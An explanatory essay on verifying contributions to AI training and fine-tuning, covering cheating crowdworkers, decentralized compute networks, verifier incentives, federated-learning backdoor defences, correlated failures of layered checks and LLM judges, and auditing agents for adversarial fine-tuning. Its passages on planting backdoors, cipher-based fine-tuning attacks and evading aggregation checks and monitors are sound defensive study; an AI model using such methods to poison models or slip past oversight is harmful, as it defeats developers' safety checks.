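Suppose two careful workers agree on 73% of the pairs they both judge. If A and B are equally common answers, their answers to two different pairs match half the time, so their score is 0.73 minus 0.50, or 0.23. Two people who always click A match every time, whether they judge the same pair or different ones, so they score zero.

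This method fails when workers copy from the same chatbot. Two such workers might agree on 95% of shared pairs and 50% of different ones, for a score of 0.45. They would earn almost twice as much as the careful workers.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues designed their version of peer prediction to remove this advantage. The developer has a chatbot answer the questions too, groups the questions by the chatbot's answers, calculates the score separately within each group, and averages the results. For example, suppose the chatbot prefers A on 100 pairs, while careful people all prefer B on 20 of them. Two careful workers agree on every shared pair, but on only 68% of different pairs in this group, so they score 0.32. Two workers who copy the chatbot always answer A, so they agree on all shared and different pairs and score zero.

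Real chatbots don't always give the same answer twice, so the developer's copy can't account for all the agreement between cheats. In tests with five language models, some agreement remained even when the developer used the same model as the cheats. The method therefore can't guarantee protection against someone who reads the answers and then cleverly combines their own judgement with a chatbot's. The requirement is weaker for simple cheats, who copy or guess on some questions and answer the rest honestly. To work against them, the method only needs careful people's answers to share more information with one another than the chatbot's answers share with each other or with people's answers. This was generally true when the developer used the same model as the cheats, but not always when it used a different one.

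The researchers then replaced some workers in real datasets with simulated cheats. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% guessed, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common answer. One dataset contained 3,459 social media comments that workers had rated as hateful, offensive or toxic, and the other contained 10,461 preference pairs. The table shows how well each method ranked honest workers above cheats, as an average ROC-AUC (0.5 is no better than guessing). The last column gives the score that each method exceeded in about 90% of the preference trials.

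| Method | Hateful | Offensive | Toxic | Preferences | Preferences, exceeded in 90% of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary peer prediction | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Peer prediction adjusted for chatbots | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The adjustment helped most with preference labels. In the worst trials, the three other methods ranked cheats above honest workers more often than not, so a company that paid by those scores would have rewarded cheating. Dawid and Skene's method often did better when all the cheats guessed or repeated common answers. Checking half of the questions with a chatbot was usually enough for the new method to beat ordinary peer prediction.

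In these tests, the developer knew which model the cheats were using, and nobody's pay depended on the score, so the results show that the method can detect cheats but not that it would discourage them. The method may also become less useful as chatbots get better at predicting what people prefer, because careful workers would then add less to the chatbot's answer.

### Deposits and pay in open networks

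An open network can impose larger penalties by requiring a stake, a deposit that participants lose if they cheat. Suppose a machine saves 10 cents by faking a task, and the organiser repeats a random 1% of tasks to check them. To make cheating unprofitable on average, the machine must lose more than $10 when caught. The organiser could not recover that much from a single task's pay, but could take it from a deposit.

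*VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for running language models on strangers' machines, though not for training them. Every participant deposits tokens, and a program on a blockchain takes them away if it finds cheating. Participants who leave must wait to withdraw their deposit, so that nobody can cheat and immediately take the money out. But a large deposit keeps out honest people who can't afford it, and an honest participant could lose money if the check flags a rounding difference as fraud.

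Other networks rely on bans and lost pay. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a live network in which remote machines write answers to mathematics problems, and a central computer uses the answers to train a model. Other machines, called validators, check random samples of the answers. The network bans a machine for about two hours if it fails the most reliable check. A second check sometimes flags honest work, so the network bans a machine only if a large share of its sampled answers fail that check.

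The network pays for the number of valid answers, and the pay rises faster than the output:

$$\text{pay}_i \propto \left(\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\right)^4$$

where $c_i$ is the number of valid answers from machine $i$. This discourages people from opening several accounts. Someone who divides the same output between two accounts gets two shares of $(1/2)^4$, or an eighth of the pay. But the formula also favours large operators enormously. The top participant produced over 7,000 answers in each six-minute round, while one high-end processor with the standard software produced about 128. By this formula, the top participant would earn roughly nine million times as much.

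Such pay also makes cheating more tempting. If cheating doubles a small participant's output, pay for that round rises about 16-fold, a gain of 15 rounds' honest pay. A two-hour ban costs 20 rounds' honest pay. If the cheater keeps the money from the first round, cheating is unprofitable only when the chance of getting caught exceeds 75%. With pay proportional to output, the gain would be one round's pay, and a 5% chance would be enough.

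Early on, some participants cheated by writing answers with a smaller model and using the correct one only to produce the proof, or by putting hints in the first few words so that the model no longer had to reason. Templar Research added the second check in response. It lists rewarding the quality of answers, not just the quantity, as an unsolved problem.

Paying for measured usefulness would address this more directly. The validator in the Covenant-72B run scored updates by how much they improved the model's predictions, and an organiser could base pay on such a score. A contributor who submitted valid but useless work would then earn little. However, two nearly identical updates may each look useful alone even though the second adds little once the first is applied, so paying for each separately would reward duplication. A contributor who hid a backdoor in an otherwise useful update would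 also earn full pay.

### Keeping verifiers honest

The people who check the work also need a reason to do it properly. If 999 of every 1,000 results are correct, a verifier who approves everything without looking is right 99.9% of the time. If a proper check costs one cent and a lazy verifier can be caught only after approving a bad result, the penalty would have to exceed $10 to make checking worthwhile, even if every wrong approval were detected.

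Wang, Qu and colleagues make laziness visible even when the result is correct:

1. The system sends verifiers their tasks in the same form as ordinary work, so that they can't easily tell whether they are checking somebody.
2. Each verifier repeats the computation and publishes a short code that fixes its result, before seeing the original machine's values.
3. The verifier compares the two sets of values and submits a sealed verdict, so that others can't copy it.
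4. The system randomly picks a few positions, and the verifier has to reveal its values there. The code from step 2 prevents it from changing them.
5. If most verifiers approve the work, those whose values match the original share the reward, and the others lose money.

A verifier who did no work has no values to reveal, so it faces a penalty on every check rather than once in 1,000. Repeating the computation takes about 1% as much work as the original, because the verifier already has the finished text and can process all of it at once. This shortcut would help when machines write answers for later training, but not when they compute updates, which take as much work to repeat as to produce.

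The system draws verifiers at random, so a small group may contain mostly attackers. If 30% of a large network is malicious, attackers form a majority in about 22% of groups of three, but in only 5% of groups of 15. A machine whose work is rejected can therefore ask for a larger group. If the larger group accepts the work, the verifiers who rejected it lose their deposits; otherwise, the machine pays for the extra checks. A single honest verifier can also challenge a result with a cryptographic proof, but this costs much more.

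### Who pays when others benefit

In federated learning, the participant who pays for a check may get only a small part of the benefit. Suppose ten hospitals train a model together, and filtering one hospital's data would cost that hospital $1,000 and prevent $5,000 of damage, spread evenly across the group. The hospital would save only $500, so it would lose money by filtering. If all ten filtered their data, each would pay $1,000 and save $5,000. A contract could require every hospital to filter or share the cost, but the hospitals would also need an auditor, because they can't see one another's data. A company that trains a model on millions of phones can't expect its users to arrange such a contract, so it would have to pay for the checks itself.

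Model hubs have the same problem on a larger scale. If a $50 scan of an adapter spares each of 10,000 users an expected loss of ten cents, the scan is worth $1,000 to them in total, but no single user has enough reason to pay for it. The hub or a popular account that repackages models could scan the adapter once for everyone. Penalties for the publisher are weak, since someone who loses a free account can usually open another.

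The law can assign some of this work to the people who modify models. The EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models duties that include documenting how they trained the model, giving information to companies that build on it, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a person or company that modifies such a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it would, for example, add information about the new training data to the existing documentation. Providers that publish a model under a free and open licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

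Few volunteers will reach this threshold. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, someone who trained all its weights further would have to use about five trillion more to reach it. A typical adapter might need ten million, less than a millionth of the original amount. These rules would not require its publisher to test it for backdoors or document its training data. Yet Lelle needed only 25 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in an adapter, so computation is a poor guide to how much harm a modification can do.

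## Whether several checks are better than one

Suppose a source check misses 20% of bad contributions, an aggregation check misses 30% and a finished-model check misses 40%. If the three fail independently, a contribution that evades one check is no more likely than any other to evade the next. The share that evades all three is then

$$0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.024$$

or 2.4%. If the same contributions evade every check, the joint miss rate is 20%, and the developer would do just as well with the source check alone. The rate can also fall below 2.4%, if whatever evades one check is especially easy for another to catch. (This treats the finished-model check as if it judged single contributions, though a real one judges the whole model.)

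Whether checks fail independently matters even more when there are more of them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety methods that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten cases if they always coincide.

Even a small overlap can account for most of the joint failures. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety work at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, singles out the probability $q_{cc}$ that a common cause defeats two barriers at once. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities that each barrier fails for reasons of its own, both fail with probability

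$$q_{cc} + (1 - q_{cc})\,q_1 q_2$$

Two checks that each miss 10% of problems for unrelated reasons together miss 1%. If a common cause also defeats both checks in 2% of cases, together they miss almost 3%, and two thirds of those misses come from the common cause. Halving one check's 10% miss rate would lower the total only to about 2.5%.

### What makes failures coincide

Checks tend to fail together when they rely on the same information or the same assumption. A malicious majority can defeat both the median and Krum, because both need most participants to be honest. A word filter and a language model that check the same training data can both miss a trait that leaves no sign in the wording. Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI systems safe against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three methods that fit into the usual way of training chatbots, including RLHF, shared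 almost all their weaknesses. The comparison was theoretical and did not measure failure rates.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often checks fail together, though it tested checks on the actions of AI agents, not on training. The test had 560 actions that a check should block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have been missed by both, but the actual figure was 5.2%. A set of 174 text patterns did slightly worse alone, missing 13.4%, but the patterns and one of the judges both missed only 1.3%, about what we would expect if their errors were independent.

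A check's own score is a poor guide to what it adds to other checks. When Yang counted referrals to a human as misses, extra patterns lowered the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that both the original rules and a panel of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions but caught two or three that each panel had let through. Combining rules and judges worked less well on a set of unfamiliar actions, where the rules alone missed 52.9% and the rules and judges more often missed the same actions.

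Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, although independent judges would be expected to do this less than once. A standard formula converts such overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges:

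$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. Dawid and Skene's method of weighting votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to overlapping errors.

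Kohli found much the same on a task of choosing the better of two answers, so a developer who has several chatbots review preference labels should expect less protection than the same number of independent reviewers would give. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random starting point of training did not remove the shared errors.

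Some cases are hard for every check, but that doesn't explain all of the overlap. Difficulty accounted for at most about a third of the lost accuracy in Kohli's tests, and for 32% to 62% of the overlap between judges in Yang's, depending on the measure. An attacker can make the overlap worse. If 2.4% of all possible bad contributions evade three checks, an attacker who can identify them will send only those. Neither study included an attacker who adapted to the checks.

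### Pairing aggregation checks with repair

A developer can try to choose two checks so that whatever helps an attacker evade one makes the other more effective. Fenaux and colleagues base their theory of backdoors in federated learning, called Hammer and Anvil, on this idea. It classifies an attack by how far the malicious updates lie from the honest ones:

$$\delta = \lVert \bar u_{\text{honest}} - \bar u_{\text{malicious}} \rVert$$

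where $\bar u$ is the expected average of each group's updates in a round. The argument has four steps:

1. Aggregation checks (the anvil) work better as $\delta$ grows. Most participants are honest, so distant updates stand out, and a rule that limits each update's influence takes most away from the largest. Above some level $\delta_1$, the check stops the backdoor.
2. A model can learn only if the server accepts some updates. A malicious update that is close enough to the honest ones will therefore pass.
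3. Repair (the hammer) works better as $\delta$ shrinks. The server trains the combined model further on clean data, which moves it toward a model that never had the backdoor. Below some level $\delta_2$, this removes the backdoor. A larger change would take so much retraining that ordinary accuracy suffers.
4. If the server uses both, an attack can succeed only when $\delta$ lies between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$.

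Suppose an aggregation check stops every attack with a $\delta$ above 5, and repair removes every backdoor with a $\delta$ below 3. An attack with a $\delta$ between 3 and 5 can still succeed. A stricter aggregation check that stops everything above 2 would close this gap. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that a pair of checks with no gap exists, where the repair threshold $\delta_2$ is at least as high as the aggregation threshold $\delta_1$.

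They support these steps with informal reasoning, not full proofs, and durability may depend on more than a single distance. Lian and colleagues tried to repair image models with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a suspected trigger and trains the model to ignore it. When the trigger's pieces lay in the corners of the picture, a backdoor divided among several attackers still worked 58% of the time after repair, compared with 35% for the undivided version. Before repair, their success rates had differed by only seven percentage points. Lian and colleagues did not measure $\delta$, so this is indirect evidence that distance may not be enough to explain durability.

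Fenaux and colleagues tested their theory on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with 20 participants. They assumed a strong attacker who knew the defence, its settings and all the honest updates in each round. The server had 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the training data, to repair the model. The repair method adapted an earlier one that starts with large training steps. These steps often destroyed the weights of federated models, so Fenaux and colleagues limited their size.

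They counted a defence as broken once the backdoor worked on at least half of the triggered images. By this standard, repair alone failed against a single malicious participant. The table shows how many malicious participants it took to break each aggregation check, alone and with repair. Two of the checks are new here. Multi-Metrics compares updates by three measures of distance and keeps the 30% with the best scores. Median-of-means averages the updates in random groups and takes the median of the averages.

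| Aggregation check | Malicious participants needed, check alone | Malicious participants needed, with repair | Attack success with repair | Accuracy with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
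| Median-of-means, repeated ten times | 2 | 2 | 94.3% | 81.2% |

In the first three rows, the last two columns are for eight malicious participants, the most that Fenaux and colleagues tried. In the other rows, those columns are for the number of malicious participants that broke the pair.

The successful pairs of checks did far better than you would expect from multiplying their separate failure rates. With eight malicious participants, the backdoor worked 98.3% of the time against FLAME alone and 98.7% against repair alone. Multiplying these gives 97%, but the backdoor worked only 13.7% of the time against both together. The two high figures come from different attacks. To get past FLAME, malicious updates have to stay close to honest ones, which leaves a weaker backdoor that repair can remove.

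However, some pairs don't work. Norm clipping and median-of-means limit malicious updates but don't discard them, and the remaining influence was apparently too strong for repair to undo. Combining methods is also not enough in itself. FLAME combines grouping, clipping and noise, but Fenaux and colleagues argue that none of these stops many attackers who each make a small change.

The three successful pairs lowered accuracy on ordinary images by between 5 and 10 percentage points, from 84.6% with eight attackers and no defence. The aggregation checks caused part of this loss. Adding repair lowered accuracy by about five points with FLAME and four with Krum, but raised it by one with Multi-Metrics.

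The same three pairs also withstood eight attackers when participants had different mixtures of images, with attack success between 13% and 38%. On handwritten digits, attack success ranged from 12% to 37%, and accuracy stayed near 98%. All of these results come from small image models, and Fenaux and colleagues leave text and audio to future work.

The repair also needs enough clean data. When Lian and colleagues gave the server only 100 clean images, ordinary fine-tuning and a method that combines it with pruning both left the backdoors in place. Neural Cleanse lowered attack success to between 12% and 58%, but it also lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. Both the repair methods and the amount of data differed, so the comparison doesn't show how many images would be enough.

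All three successful pairs require the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. Norm clipping can work with hidden updates, but the pair that included it failed against four attackers. The 50% mark also favours the defence, because a backdoor that works on 35.5% of triggered images counts as defeated. Someone who can try five images would still succeed at least once about 89% of the time, if each image has the same independent chance of working.

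The attacks may also have been too weak. Fenaux and colleagues reused the ones they had designed for the aggregation checks because, according to the theory, the best attack on an aggregation check is also the best attack on that check combined with repair. If the theory is wrong about this, a better attack on the combination may exist. Failed attempts by outsiders to break the combination would be stronger evidence. The results make the conjecture plausible for small image models but don't prove it.

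### Combined checks on language models

There is less evidence for language models, but one federated test gave an even clearer result. Zhao and colleagues combined their data filter, ProtegoFed, with FreqFed, an aggregation check that groups similar updates and discards the rest. In the test, 40% of the organisations were malicious, and the honest ones had also received poisoned data from their users. The backdoor worked about 98% of the time with FreqFed alone, 40% with the data filter alone and never with both.

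Once the filter had cleaned the honest organisations' data, their updates no longer carried the backdoor, and the malicious organisations' updates stood out. The source check created the honest majority that the aggregation check needs. The malicious organisations sent false information to mislead the filter, but the experiment did not include updates designed to evade FreqFed as well.

An aggregation check may add little if malicious updates look normal. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes participants who train on data that weakens a chatbot's safety in general. The server could hardly distinguish their updates from honest ones, so the paper instead proposes that the server repair the finished model by training it on examples of safe behaviour generated with a language model.

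Source and finished-model checks can also share information. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) studied services that let customers fine-tune a company's model on their own data. An AI agent examined each fine-tuning job and scored its risk from 0 to 10. The test included five harmless jobs and eight kinds of attack. Every attack used training examples that looked harmless one at a time. The table shows how detection changed with the tools available to the agent.

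| Tools | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test of the finished model | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, and questions to the model before and after training | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus the standard safety test | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training data, questions, and a safety test the agent could adapt | 47.7% | 57.6% |
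| The same, plus summaries of all the data | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The agent used the training data to work out what to test for. In one case, it learned a cipher from the examples and used it to ask a harmful question. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned model gave a dangerous answer. Without the data, a tester would have had little reason to try the cipher, and reading the data alone could not have shown how the model would respond.

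Adding tools did not always help, as in the drop to 4.2%. But each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% false-positive rate allows only one false alarm. A few high scores for harmless jobs can push the threshold so high that the check misses nearly everything. At a 5% false-positive rate, the same tools detected 59.5%. A developer who adds a tool therefore needs to retest the whole combination with many more harmless cases.

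Two safeguards can cover each other's weaknesses and still fail against a combined attack. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to keep language models with 6.9 billion weights from helping with biological weapons: removing related text before training, and circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics after that training. Models trained on filtered text could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which circuit breaking prevented. Further training, even on unrelated text, soon undid the effect of circuit breaking, while the effect of filtering lasted through 10,000 steps of training on relevant text. The combination did best overall, but no version withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing information.

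### The costs of adding checks

A bad contribution has to evade every check, so the miss rates of independent checks multiply. But any one check can reject a good contribution, so adding checks can also lose more honest work. Three independent checks with false-positive rates of 5% each would together reject 14.3% of good contributions. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that many data filters with high detection rates in controlled tests are impractical at scale for this reason.

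A developer can instead reject a contribution only if two checks both flag it. Suppose each misses 20% of bad contributions and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | Bad contributions missed | Good contributions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reject if either check flags it | 4% | 9.75% |
| Reject only if both checks flag it | 36% | 0.25% |

The stricter condition for rejection helps only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both checks flag the same unusual but honest hospitals, those hospitals are still rejected.

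O'Brien and colleagues used the second rule to keep more text and save computation. A keyword search, which takes little computation, flagged 9.36% of the documents in the last phase of pretraining. A classifier then checked only the flagged documents and cleared almost half, so 4.96% of all the documents in that phase were removed. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computation used for training because it skipped most of the documents.

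Other checks take time as well as money. Testing the finished model delays its release, and a failed test may mean repeating the training. Even an accurate check can be useless if it comes too late. If a hub scans an adapter a week after publication, thousands of people may already have downloaded it.

A second check may also make people less careful with the first. Suppose a hub's scan and a user's own test each miss 20% of backdoored adapters independently, for a joint rate of 4%. If users trust the scan and test only half of what they download, the joint rate rises to 12%:

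$$0.2 \times (0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1) = 0.12$$

If the hub relies on users in the same way and scans only half of its adapters, the joint rate is 36%, which is worse than one careful check. The programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this mistake when they assumed the network had already verified their files. A hub can reduce the risk by stating which version of an adapter it scanned and what the scan can't detect, so users know what they still need to test.

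### Dividing a budget between two points

Suppose a developer has $40,000 for a source check and a finished-model check. No amount of money would enable the source check to catch the last 20% of bad contributions, or the finished-model check the last 30%. Each $10,000 spent on a check halves the rest of its misses. If the developer spends $x$ and $y$, in units of $10,000, the miss rates are

$$m_{\text{source}} = 0.2 + 0.8 \times 2^{-x} \qquad\qquad m_{\text{model}} = 0.3 + 0.7 \times 2^{-y}$$

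The table compares five ways to divide the money. Full overlap means that everything the better check misses also evades the other one.

| Source check | Finished-model check | Source misses | Finished-model misses | Joint misses, independent | Joint misses, full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $0 | 25% | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | 30% | 65% | 19.5% | 30% |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | 40% | 47.5% | 19% | 40% |
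| $10,000 | $30,000 | 60% | 38.8% | 23.3% | 38.8% |
| $0 | $40,000 | 100% | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |

An equal split is best if the checks fail independently, but it is the worst choice in the table if their failures overlap completely, in which case the developer should spend everything on the source check. Spending $30,000 at the source is a reasonable choice for a developer who doesn't know how much the failures overlap. It is only half a point worse than the equal split if failures are independent, and it slightly beats a single check if the joint miss rate is halfway between the two extremes.

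The case for checking at the source would be even stronger if finding a problem late meant paying for a second training run. It would be weaker if the developer mainly feared mistakes in combining the contributions, which checks at the source cannot find.

The developer can estimate the overlap by adding known bad contributions to a trial run and counting how many evade both checks. With 200 bad contributions and the $30,000 split, about 39 would evade both if failures were independent and about 60 if they overlapped completely. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of attack the developer thought to include.
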